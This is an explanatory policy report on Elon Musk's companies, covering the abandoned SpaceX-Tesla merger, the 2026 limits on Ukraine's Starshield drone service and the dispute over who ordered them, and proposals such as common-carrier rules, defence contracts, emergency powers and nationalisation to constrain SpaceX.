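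The department reasoned that China or Russia could order a company to hand over data or interfere with vehicles, and that this risk was serious enough to justify a ban. It did not have to show that anyone had sabotaged a car. The rule applies based on who controls the supplier as well as on the product, so it can treat two identical cars differently. It also gave the industry years to replace parts, and companies can apply for exceptions.

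This precedent is useful to governments that worry about Starlink or Tesla, but less so to American critics of Musk. The rule depends on emergency powers over foreign threats, which do not let the department ban an American carmaker because of its American owner. Other countries can apply the same reasoning to American companies. In 2021 the Chinese military barred Teslas from its sites because of their cameras. The military would probably have been more worried if one of the Pentagon's main space contractors had owned Tesla.

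### The failed merger with Tesla

After Musk suggested a merger of SpaceX and Tesla on 20 October 2026, each company disclosed that it had formed a special committee of directors, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026) noted that the deal would have been the largest merger in history.

The committees had a harder job than the companies had faced in the xAI merger. Tesla was already public, and Musk held only about 20 per cent of its votes, too few for the common-control exemption, so the companies would have had to notify the American agencies and wait. They would also have had to agree on a price that Tesla's other shareholders could accept. *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026) quoted Stuart Pearson, an analyst at Oxcap, who thought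 SpaceX would be overpaying and valued Tesla at $180 a share.

Tesla's shareholders also stood to lose influence. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Musk could have held about 74 per cent of the votes in the combined company if his ten-vote shares had carried over. That would have given him the same nearly unchallengeable control over the software of millions of cars that he has over Starlink. The talks ended on 7 December without a deal.

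No competition authority had ruled on the merger by then. Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, quotes a former Justice Department official who considered the antitrust risks real. The official also said that regulators tend to see vertical mergers as good for competition because they can make supply chains more efficient. SpaceX and Tesla could plausibly have made that argument. They were already planning Terafab, a chip factory, with Intel, and Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do computer-based office work. A merged company could have planned those projects without negotiating over who owned the results.

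Ehsan (2026), in *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger*, reported that the state's incoming attorney general might use a 1983 Texas law to slow the deal. The most natural competition objections would have been that Tesla could keep assistants other than Grok out of its cars, or that SpaceX could give other carmakers worse terms for satellite connections. It would have been hard to prove that either was likely, because buyers can choose many other cars, carmakers mostly use mobile networks, and Tesla had already put Grok in its cars without a merger. A court would probably have needed evidence that satellite links were becoming essential for cars and that SpaceX's competitors could not supply them. The stronger objections, about remote control and one person's power over several networks, are not mainly about competition, so a court reviewing the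 merger might have given them little weight.

SpaceX and Tesla can still work together by contract. SpaceX said in June that they had agreed only on a general framework for Terafab and had not settled the financial terms of either project. The directors of the two companies will have to negotiate those terms while Musk is chief executive of both.

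## The limits on Ukraine's military satellite service in October and November 2026

Ukraine's armed forces rely on Starshield for drones that fly too fast for an ordinary Starlink connection. The US government buys the service from SpaceX. In mid-October 2026, Starshield stopped working on fast-moving drones. In November, less than three weeks after the service recovered, Ukraine reported new limits. Elon Musk, the White House and two members of President Trump's cabinet gave conflicting explanations. At the start of December, a senior NATO official still could not tell who was making the decisions.

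### The refinery dispute and the October limits

In early October the United States and Ukraine were arguing over Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the strikes for high energy prices, which were hurting Republicans before the November elections, though experts mainly blamed the American and Israeli war with Iran. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff told Ukrainian officials that the attacks frustrated Washington. They also defended a deal under which Russia would supply diesel to the United States and other markets. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the American decision "weak", and Trump called for elections in Ukraine. American officials also privately threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026),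 a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Military terminals on fast-moving drones began to lose their connection during the night of 13 to 14 October, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), a summary of press reports. Ukraine had no warning. According to a letter by nine US senators, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026), Ukraine's tests on 14 October reportedly found that the connection failed above about 63 miles per hour, while SpaceX reportedly acknowledged a limit of 100 miles per hour. The lower figure is about 100 km/h, so someone may have confused the units. The limit may also have risen after the first tests, because a person in Ukraine's defence ministry said on 15 October that terminals were working at up to 160 km/h, or about 100 miles per hour.

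Trump later said that the restrictions were gone, but Ukrainian forces were still reporting disruptions on 23 October, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims, defence officials say* (2026). Zelensky announced the next day that Starlink and Starshield were back to their previous speeds. Hallas (2026) also reported the recovery in *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions*.

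Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people died because of the limits. Two senators later wrote that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks while the limits were in force, but the newspaper headline they cited gave totals of 1,600 bombs and 2,300 drones for a single week. Interceptor drones are not built to stop bombs, and Ukraine has other defences against drones, so the figure is weak evidence of how many attacks got through because of the limits.

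### Why a speed limit disables an interceptor

An interceptor drone destroys an attacking drone by ramming it or exploding beside it. If the interceptor carries a satellite terminal, the terminal sends video to a pilot, who may be hundreds of kilometres away, and receives the pilot's steering commands. The interceptor can still fly faster than the limit, but the pilot then loses both the video and the controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*, put the limit at 161 km/h.

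A pilot who stays below that speed will rarely catch anything. The Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia uses most, flies at roughly 185 km/h. An interceptor flying at 250 km/h would catch a Shahed 5 km ahead in less than five minutes, while one flying at 160 km/h would fall another 25 km behind every hour.

The pilot could instead wait in the Shahed's path, but the two drones would then approach each other at 345 km/h and cover the last 500 metres in about five seconds, leaving little time to correct the aim. According to *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026), Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 can reach 600 km/h, which would leave the pilot just over two seconds. Even without the limit, few interceptors could chase a Geran-5 flying at full speed, but a faster interceptor can reach its path from farther away.

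Pilots can also control interceptors by ordinary radio, which the limit does not affect. Those interceptors must stay within range of a ground antenna, so they are less useful far behind Russian lines.

The limit also makes Ukraine's strike drones easier to shoot down. A drone that flies 200 km to its target takes 60 minutes at 200 km/h and 75 minutes at 160 km/h, which gives Russian air defences 15 more minutes to find it.

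### The November limits

On 12 November Zelensky said that Starshield had suffered "significant disruptions" for several days, along more than 700 miles of front line and in Russian-held areas. He was meeting European leaders in Ireland at the time and also saw Kushner and Witkoff, who had just met Vladimir Putin in Moscow. *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026) reports that SpaceX told Axios the information was "false" and said, "There has been no change."

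Zelensky said SpaceX had also told Ukraine's defence ministry that it was not imposing any restrictions and that the problem was technical. He did not believe this, because Ukraine was testing the connection every day in different directions and kept finding the same limit (Hourani, 2026, *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*).

A senior member of the Ukrainian military told Myronyshena that by late November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026). Even this limit weakens Ukraine's defences, because its forces usually intercept attack drones over occupied land. If they have to wait until a jet-powered drone reaches Ukrainian-held territory, they often intercept it too late to protect power plants and other infrastructure, according to h.ua's *Зеленський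 про роботу Starshield і обмеження* (2026). Zelensky had warned that the restrictions endangered energy supplies ahead of winter, PBS News reported in *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses ahead of winter* (2026).

Ukraine was already barred from using Starshield against targets inside Russia. Zelensky also argued that the boundary, by extending part of that ban to occupied land, amounted to "partially recognizing" that the land was not Ukraine's.

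Reports of the military effect vary. A Ukrainian official said that all Starshield missions were failing by the third day of the new limit. Two weeks later, Myronyshena's military sources said that some strike missions had suffered very high losses and others had been cancelled. The official may have exaggerated or meant only missions that required high speed, or Ukraine's forces may have adapted since. On 1 December, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported that Ukraine was adapting (*Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*).

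SpaceX's statement that nothing had changed could be literally true if the October recovery never fully reached the occupied areas. But an incomplete recovery would contradict Zelensky's announcement on 24 October that the previous speeds had returned, and would not explain why Ukraine noticed new disruptions in November.

Zelensky said in late November that the United States had sent "positive signals" and that service was normal over Ukrainian-held land. On 2 December, Vivdych (2026) reported in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that Musk said he had restricted only Starlink. On 6 December, the Russian state broadcaster RT quoted Zelensky as saying that Ukraine's access to Starshield was still limited (*Зеленский заявил о сохраняющихся ограничениях доступа ВСУ к Starshield*, 2026).

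### Who ordered the limits

ABC News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) said the conflicting explanations had created "a blame game of sorts". Reuters traced the October order to the White House, while *The Wall Street Journal* attributed the limits to Musk. The *Telegraph* also reported that Musk had personally initiated them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026). The Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) includes accounts from Trump and his vice president, JD Vance.

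| Who gave the account | Account | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two US officials and a Western official | The order came from inside the White House | Reuters, in The Straits Times |
| *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Telegraph* | Musk was behind the limits | The two newspapers |
| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decide on limits to Starshield | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
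| Trump | He did not order any restrictions | Associated Press |
| Vance | He hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk | Associated Press |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | SpaceX could impose limits on its own under its terms of service | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Decisions about access to Starlink were SpaceX's | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
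| The White House | The October disruption was a "technical malfunction" | h.ua |
| SpaceX | It made no change to Ukraine's access in November | Cook |

A malfunction is the least likely of these explanations. The limit was a round number, 100 miles per hour, and in November it followed the boundary of Russian-held land. SpaceX had also reportedly acknowledged a restriction at that speed in October. An engineer could have applied the wrong setting by accident, but that is less likely because the same limit appeared twice.

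Reuters gave the most specific account of an order: its sources said Defense Department leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. A senior Ukrainian official said that when Ukrainian officials called Washington for an explanation, they were told it was a White House decision. This supports the Reuters account, though the people who answered those calls may have been repeating the same second-hand information. Reuters' sources did not identify who in the White House made the decision or who carried it out.

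Trump's denial does not rule out an order from one of his aides. A senior US official told Reuters that "no such request was ever made by the president", but the White House did not respond when Reuters asked whether another official had made one. Hegseth's comment does not settle the matter either, because SpaceX could have had the right to limit the service without using it.

The accounts of a White House order and of a decision by Musk could both be true. An official could have asked for the limits and Musk approved them, which would fit Vance's hint. The timing is consistent with either account, because the White House wanted to pressure Ukraine over the refineries and SpaceX had objected to Ukraine's use of Starlink for drone attacks since at least 2023.

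There is good evidence that somebody chose to limit the service, but not enough to say who. The evidence about November is weaker still, because Reuters' sources spoke only about October. Katola reports that senior Ukrainian officials told the *Financial Times* they saw the second limit as pressure during peace talks, but that was their interpretation of the timing. Zelensky said that SpaceX was technically responsible and that he did not know who had made the political decision.

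### Who controls Starshield

Some of the confusion arises because "Starshield" refers to more than one arrangement. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, including a network of spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office. Ukraine's service instead runs over the commercial Starlink satellites, and the US government buys it under a contract with SpaceX, according to a letter to Musk from Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee.

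Musk's claim that the US government owns and controls Starshield therefore fits the dedicated satellites much better than Ukraine's service. For that service, the US government has a contract, but SpaceX owns the satellites and runs the network. Whoever ordered the limits, SpaceX probably had to apply them or give someone else the means to do so.

It is less clear who had the right to change the service. Himes wrote that the use of commercial satellites "in no way" authorises SpaceX to make changes unilaterally. Hegseth suggested the opposite. His department could help settle this by publishing the relevant part of the contract, with any sensitive details removed.

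The nine senators understood that the US Space Force administers at least some of the contracts for Ukraine's service, and they wrote that Ukraine had no speed limit before October. If the contract promised service without a speed limit, the government would normally have needed an authorised contracting officer to change it. A properly approved limit should therefore have left a written record. If the Space Force has no such record, either SpaceX acted alone or somebody in the government bypassed the usual process.

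Ukraine uses the service, but the US government is SpaceX's customer. If the government asked for the limits, SpaceX was following its customer's instructions, and the decision resembled a cut in military aid. If SpaceX acted alone, it restricted a service that the government had paid for. Ukraine would have had little protection in either case, since it does not appear to be a party to the contract.

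Musk distinguishes Starshield from ordinary Starlink. In late October he acknowledged that SpaceX had slowed Starlink in Ukraine. He accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence adviser to Zelensky, called the remarks "very strange" and said that Starlink already had a speed limit as low as 43 miles per hour over Ukraine, so Ukrainian forces could not use it for strikes beyond the immediate front line.

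Even if Musk was right about the terms of service, that would justify limiting only the civilian service and would not explain why terminals on the government's contract stopped working at high speed. The NATO official said the alliance could not form a complete picture because the two systems had different restrictions at different times and in different regions.

### The inquiries in Washington

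The nine senators, five Democrats and four Republicans, wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, on 15 October. They asked him to find out whether any US officials had ordered or approved the limits, or known about them in advance. They also asked him to investigate why American personnel in Ukraine had been unable to reach shelters during Russian air raids. The senators acknowledged that the cause was unclear, and it may have been a separate problem with intelligence sharing.

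Moring declined to investigate the disruptions on 27 October. His office had first suggested that the senators take their questions to the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. The under secretary's office replied that the disruptions were a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Moring's spokeswoman said he might reconsider if new information emerged.

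This was a weak reason to refuse. The Air Force and Space Force can check whether anyone changed the contract, but they would be examining their own conduct, and they are poorly placed to question senior Pentagon officials. Moring could not have compelled White House aides to explain themselves, but he could have asked the Pentagon's leaders about the message that Reuters described.

Other members of Congress wrote to SpaceX and the White House. Four senators sought records from SpaceX, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Seek SpaceX Records on Reported Ukraine Satellite Limits* (2026). On 23 October, House members from Silicon Valley asked the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, for a government-wide investigation. In their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they also questioned whether SpaceX should receive more than $700 million in public money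 for rural broadband. They argued that either a private contractor had made a life-and-death decision or Trump had ordered one. This leaves out the possibility that an aide acted without orders from Trump, or that officials and SpaceX decided together.

After the November disruption, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, two Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told Musk to preserve all records about Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine. The committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen, Senator Coons Demand Elon Musk Preserve Documents* (2026) announced the demand on 13 November. The demand covers contracts, network logs, software instructions and the names of anyone who authorised or made a change, from 1 September onwards. It also covers messages on personal devices and encrypted apps. These records should show when someone changed the settings and on whose instructions.

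The senators asked SpaceX to answer their questions by 30 November and to confirm in writing by then that it was preserving the records. As members of the minority party, they could not force the company to comply. Democrats gained at least eight Senate seats in November, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Ask Musk to Preserve Documents On Starlink* (2026), and from January their majority will let them issue subpoenas through the committees they control. Shaheen and Thom Tillis, the Republican who helped lead the October request, are both leaving the Senate, so other members will have to continue the work.

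Himes wrote to Musk on 20 November that his staff had asked several times for a briefing without getting a substantive response. He wanted SpaceX to explain which parts of Ukraine had service, why it had changed and whether a government official had directed the changes. He warned that it would be difficult for him to keep supporting money for the government-owned systems that SpaceX is developing until he got satisfactory answers. Cohen, Hansler and Atwood (2026) reported the warning in *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers*. Himes had also conveyed his concerns to the administration.

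Withholding that money would put pressure on SpaceX, but it could also delay the government-owned satellites that would give the Pentagon a network less dependent on the company's commercial one. Shaheen and Coons noted that the government bought Starshield partly because it wanted more control over its communications. Conditions on future contracts, such as a ban on unapproved changes and a requirement to record every limit on service, might address Himes's concern without delaying the satellites.

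### Whether SpaceX's AI business played a part

No documented evidence shows that SpaceX's ownership of an AI developer played any role in the limits. Himes did not mention Grok or AI in his letter, and the records that Shaheen and Coons demanded concern contracts, network controls and contacts with the government. SpaceX could have limited the service just as easily before it bought xAI in February.

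The merger could have had an indirect effect, because AI sales to the government gave SpaceX slightly more to lose by refusing a White House request. But its launch and satellite contracts were already a strong reason to cooperate, and no one has reported that AI sales came up in the discussions.

AI could eventually make Ukraine less vulnerable to such limits. An interceptor that can use its own camera and software to recognise and follow its target needs a pilot for less of the flight, so losing the satellite connection in the final chase would matter less.

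## Proposals to limit the owners' power

The limits on Ukraine's service in October 2026 prompted proposals to restrain SpaceX, ranging from tougher contracts to nationalisation. Most came from commentators rather than legislators, and few included details of how they would work. Some would restrict only the company, while others would transfer its power to the US government, which may have ordered the October limits.

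### Common-carrier rules for satellites and rockets

Congress could end the argument over Starlink's status by declaring satellite internet a common-carrier service. SpaceX would then have to meet reasonable requests for service, treat customers alike, and ask the FCC before withdrawing from a community. Galloway (2026), in *Nationalize SpaceX*, cites household utilities as a familiar example of this kind of control. Many are private companies, but the state sets their rates, and they often need its approval to cut off a customer's heat in winter.

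Carrier status could also protect SpaceX from blame. Musk said in 2023 that SpaceX would have been complicit in an attack if it had granted a Ukrainian request for coverage the year before. Slow Boring's *Don't let Elon Musk monopolize space compute*, an article in a political newsletter, notes that nobody holds a phone company responsible for what its callers do. A satellite company that had to serve everyone could likewise argue that it wasn't responsible for what its customers did.

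The main drawback is slower decisions. The law would need an exception for emergencies such as stolen terminals, and SpaceX could be tempted to call every disputed cut-off an emergency. Congress could let SpaceX act first and explain its decision to the FCC within a few days. The duty would not cover the Ukrainian military's service unless Congress extended it to individually negotiated contracts and to customers abroad.

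Slow Boring proposed common-carrier rules for SpaceX's rockets rather than for Starlink. SpaceX could charge whatever it liked for a launch, but it would have to publish its prices and offer them to everyone, including companies that want to put AI data centres in orbit. Congress could relax the rules once three or four strong launch companies were competing.

Even with published prices, rivals would pay more for a launch than SpaceX does. Suppose a launch costs SpaceX $50 million and its list price is $150 million. A rival AI developer pays $150 million. SpaceX's own AI business pays the same price, but $100 million of that is profit for SpaceX's launch business, so SpaceX as a whole spends only $50 million. To close the gap, a regulator would have to cap the price, which the newsletter did not propose.

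Some of its readers objected that there was no orbital data centre market for SpaceX to monopolise, and that Congress should wait until the company had harmed someone. Waiting is reasonable while the technology is unproven, but it would be riskier if other companies began designing satellites that only SpaceX's rockets could carry.

### Separating the businesses

Slow Boring would have preferred the government to block SpaceX's merger with xAI. It argued that, apart from Musk's role in both companies, the only reason to combine them was to reduce competition. But xAI's need for Starlink's profits was another reason. The merger is now complete, so to undo it the government would have to sue and prove that it is likely to harm competition.

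Undoing the merger would change little if Musk kept control of both companies, as he had before February 2026. The courts faced the same problem when railroads moved their coal mines into companies that were separate only on paper. A real separation would require Musk to sell one of the businesses or give up most of his votes in it.

Separation would remove Starlink's motive to hold back other AI developers, but it would not protect Ukraine's drones. It would also deprive the satellite business of the AI revenue that can now help fund it.

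### Access for rival AI

The European Commission has made Meta give rival chatbots free access to WhatsApp during its investigation. A permanent duty to provide access would need a rule on price. Narechania and Sitaraman, legal scholars who studied concentration in the AI industry, favour non-discrimination rules, under which a chatbot company would pay the same as any other business.

Under such a rule, Meta could not charge a chatbot for its replies on WhatsApp, because it does not charge an airline for replying to a customer within 24 hours. If chatbots imposed heavy costs, Meta could recover them only by charging every business for replies, including small shops that now answer customers for free. A fee based on the cost of carrying each message would avoid this, but a regulator would have to examine Meta's accounts to set it.

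The EU could also extend to AI assistants the Digital Markets Act's rule on messaging apps, which covers competing messaging services. Companies would then know their duties in advance, and a start-up would not have to survive until a competition case ended. Critics say such rules can delay useful features, as Apple said when it held some back in Europe.

### Contracts that forbid sudden limits

General Azmundus, a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Who Controls the Switch When National Security Depends on a Private Company?* (2026) that Congress has options short of nationalisation. The writer suggests that defence contracts should guarantee continuous service, set out a documented procedure for restricting access, and give the government clear operating rights in an emergency.

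For Ukraine, a contract could bar SpaceX from changing the speed limit or coverage area without a written order from a named contracting officer. SpaceX would have to warn Ukrainian commanders before each change, except in an emergency such as a hacked terminal, and record the change in a log that neither the company nor the government could alter. According to *Throttling Ukraine's Starlink access heightens concerns over Musk* (Reed, 2026), Ukrainian forces had no warning in October, and the defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said the limit caused several missions to fail. A few hours' notice would have given commanders time to postpone some of those missions.

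The requirement for a named officer could matter as much as the notice. According to Galloway, a US official told *The Economist* that the restrictions bypassed the Pentagon. If that is right, SpaceX would have broken a contract with this requirement even if someone in the White House had asked for the restrictions. An official with the authority to change the contract could still have approved them, but would have had to sign the order.

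The Pentagon has tried to stop suppliers from restricting how it uses their products. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to Lawfare. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company, then moved to label it a supply-chain risk.

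That dispute shows the danger of making such a clause too broad. If Israel's contract with Microsoft had allowed any lawful use, Microsoft might not have been able to restrict the military unit that was reportedly storing Palestinians' phone calls. A narrower clause could let a supplier state its limits before signing but forbid it from adding new ones without notice.

SpaceX might charge more for these promises, and it has few competitors to keep the price down. Enforcement is a harder problem. Only the US government, as the customer, could sue SpaceX for a breach, unless the contract gave Ukraine that right too. General Azmundus also points out that a contract does not give the government technical control of the network. If SpaceX broke its promise during an attack, a court could award damages months later.

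### Oversight inside the companies

An independent monitor could check the company's decisions from within. In September 2026 several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including SpaceX, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

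These auditors will probably not examine decisions about who gets a network connection, because the accord concerns AI and an engineer can cap a satellite terminal's speed without using an AI model. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, due by the end of January 2027, could cover network decisions, most naturally those that an AI system helps to make.

Meta's Oversight Board is a partial model. Since 2020 this outside board has reviewed some of Meta's decisions to remove posts, and Meta has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts. A similar body for satellite service would need staff with security clearances, access to the network's logs, and protection from the owner. Musk can choose every SpaceX director, so a committee of SpaceX's board would be a weak check on him. An outside monitor who reported to Congress would be harder to ignore, but would usually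 learn of a cut-off after it had happened.

### Section 706 and the president's emergency powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) already lets the president take control of communications networks. It gives the president more freedom over radio than over wired communications.

| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | War or a threat of war |
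| What the president can do | Suspend FCC rules, close stations, or let a government department use or control them | The same for wire facilities |
| When the power ends | The section sets no date | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress votes to end it |

Starlink communicates by radio, so the looser rules apply. The section covers stations within the jurisdiction of the United States. SpaceX's American ground stations clearly qualify, and its satellites probably do too, because the FCC licenses them.

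The president could therefore put the Space Force in charge of Starlink during an emergency, but the government would have to pay. The president decides what compensation is fair. If the owner disagrees, it receives 75 per cent of that amount and can sue for the rest of what it believes it is owed. If the president valued a month's use at $1 billion and SpaceX wanted $1.6 billion, SpaceX would get $750 million at once and could ask a court for another $850 million.

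A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of only $5,000, but its executives could go to prison for a year. If the company meant to help a foreign country, the fine rises to $20,000 and the possible prison term to as much as 20 years.

Section 706 also lets the president give essential messages priority during a war. But that power applies only to carriers, and Starlink's broadband is not a common-carrier service under current law. Making it one would therefore expand both customers' rights and the president's power over Starlink.

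In JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce criticises the section. The law does not define a national emergency, and the president can declare one without Congress's consent. Joyce worries most that a president could warn mobile companies to stop carrying unwelcome news or risk losing their networks, and might never have to issue a formal order. President Roosevelt used these powers three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when he issued an order on the use and control of radio stations that stayed in force until 1947, so Joyce is wrong that no president has used them since 1934. According to Gigafact, senators from both parties have proposed amending the section, which some people call an internet "kill switch".

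### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would let the government buy service from SpaceX without taking over its network. Under Title I of the act, the president can make a company accept a defence contract and fulfil it before other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. If SpaceX refused to renew the contract for Ukraine's service, the president could try to use this power to make the company keep providing it.

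The Defense Production Act no longer allows the government to requisition property. That power lapsed in 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2024). The act still allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities, but no president has done so since the Cold War, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers the law ambiguous on whether the government could override a company's limits on how customers use its product. An expert quoted by Courthouse News said that no government had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service.

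Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them for five years and limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. On 8 October the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). It was therefore still using at least the funding powers after 30 September.

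In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence until the act became a general tool for intervening in the economy. The refinery money is an example. A president could stretch the meaning in the same way to favour or punish a satellite company.

### Nationalising SpaceX or Starlink

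In October 2026 Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, urged Democrats to "lay the groundwork for nationalizing Starlink and SpaceX". He argued that the companies depended on federal contracts and subsidies, and that one person should not own infrastructure so important to defence. *Taking a Stand Against Musk* (Maloney, 2026) reports that Musk called the idea "stealing companies" and said Reich should go to prison. *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right* (Keith, 2026) reports that conservative opponents of President Trump also joined the debate, including Jonathan V. Last of the news site *The Bulwark*.

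Harold Meyerson, an editor at *The American Prospect*, argues for nationalization at more length in Portside's *SpaceX Is a De Facto Government Agency. It Should Be Nationalized* (2026). He writes that Boeing built the bombers that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki but did not choose the targets. He thinks Musk gained that kind of influence because the government spent 45 years hiring companies to do work it had once done itself. The comparison is sound if Musk himself set the limits on Ukraine's use of Starlink, but if the White House set them, SpaceX's position was closer to Boeing's than Meyerson allows.

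In *Too Big to Nationalize*, Brock (2026) lists the replies he received after making a similar argument on X. Some people said that private property was close to sacred, and others that SpaceX was too big to take over. One called Starlink "a commercial network with a TOS agreement", meaning that customers had accepted its terms of service. Brock answers that a company's duties to the public change once its product becomes critical infrastructure. That supports stricter regulation, but to justify public ownership, he would also have to show that regulation could not work.

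The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, so nationalisation would be a forced purchase. SpaceX's June share sale valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, roughly a quarter of annual federal spending. Buying only Starlink would cost less, and it would avoid putting a president in charge of the social network X and the answers its chatbot, Grok, gives.

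Congress would have to pass a law to nationalise a network. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without one, even during the Korean War. Section 706 of the Communications Act authorises temporary control of radio stations, but it does not transfer ownership.

Hartmann (2026) argues in *Is It Time to Nationalize Starlink or Even SpaceX?* that the United States has repeatedly taken over companies. The closest precedent is from the First World War, when the government controlled the telephone and telegraph networks for a year. It left the companies' managers in place, raised rates, and gave the networks back in 1919. Galloway cites the 1944 seizure of a plant belonging to the retailer Montgomery Ward, when soldiers carried the company's chairman out of his office. He stresses that such wartime seizures were meant to be temporary.

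Galloway calls nationalisation "a dimmer, not a switch", because the government can take some control without buying a whole company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the U.S. government received a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in SpaceX could require the company to get government approval before limiting its service to the military. But the legal basis for such stakes is uncertain. Press (2026) finds in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its shares in key suppliers.

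All these forms of state control would stop Musk from cutting off Ukraine against the government's wishes, but none would stop a president from doing it. If the order in October came from the White House, a state-owned Starlink would probably have carried it out too, and there would have been no private owner to refuse it. People in other countries would also depend directly on American foreign policy for their connection.

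Meyerson accepts that Trump's whims govern national security too, but argues that a president eventually leaves office, while Musk can stay in charge of SpaceX indefinitely. Elections give Americans a remedy that SpaceX's customers lack, but it is slow, and Ukrainians do not vote in them. A publicly owned Starlink would need a law limiting the president's power to disconnect people, and a court or independent agency to enforce it. Congress could impose the same restrictions on a private Starlink at far less cost.

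### Paying for a second network

Governments can reduce an owner's power without regulation if they have another network to use. Averre describes the European and Ukrainian projects, and *Europe Doesn't Want Elon Musk's SpaceX to Hold Its Phone Networks Hostage* (Gil, 2026) covers the plan by four mobile operators. A dash in the table means there is no firm figure.

| Network | Size | Cost | Timing | Rockets |
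|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eutelsat OneWeb | More than 600 satellites | Up to $10,000 for a terminal | Already in service | SpaceX will launch the first 32 satellites of its renewal programme |
| IRIS², for the EU | 348 satellites planned | €10.6 billion when the EU signed the contract in 2024, and rising | First launches in 2029 at the earliest | European rockets, if enough are available |
| Amazon Leo | More than 3,200 satellites planned | At least $10 billion in Amazon's original budget | Still being built | Several companies, including SpaceX |
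| OBRIA, for Ukraine | One test satellite | — | Launched on 1 October 2026 | SpaceX |
| ICEYE and Nokia, for Ukraine | — | — | First satellites of the companies' wider programme in 2028 | — |
| Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Vodafone and Telefónica | A letter of intent to explore a joint bid for radio frequencies | — | Signed on 19 October 2026 | A satellite partner would provide the satellites |

OneWeb is the only European or Ukrainian network that could serve an army now, but it is a poor substitute for Starlink on the battlefield. Even its portable military terminal weighs about nine kilograms, too heavy for a small interceptor drone. Replacing the 25,000 Starlink terminals that Poland bought for Ukraine could cost up to $250 million at $10,000 each, not including service. Poland paid about $89 million for the Starlink terminals and their subscriptions. Equipping one unit in ten as a backup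 would cut the hardware cost to $25 million and could keep headquarters and hospitals online even if drones lost their connection.

The four operators aim instead to connect ordinary phones to satellites. They would build the ground network in Europe and let other mobile companies use it. The European Commission has proposed reserving some of the necessary frequencies for European companies. That would help them compete with Starlink's phone service, but it could leave customers with a more expensive or less capable service.

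Amazon Leo could eventually come closer to Starlink's scale. It would protect a government against a decision by Musk, but Amazon and SpaceX are both American, so a US president could pressure them at the same time. A European network would be less exposed to that risk.

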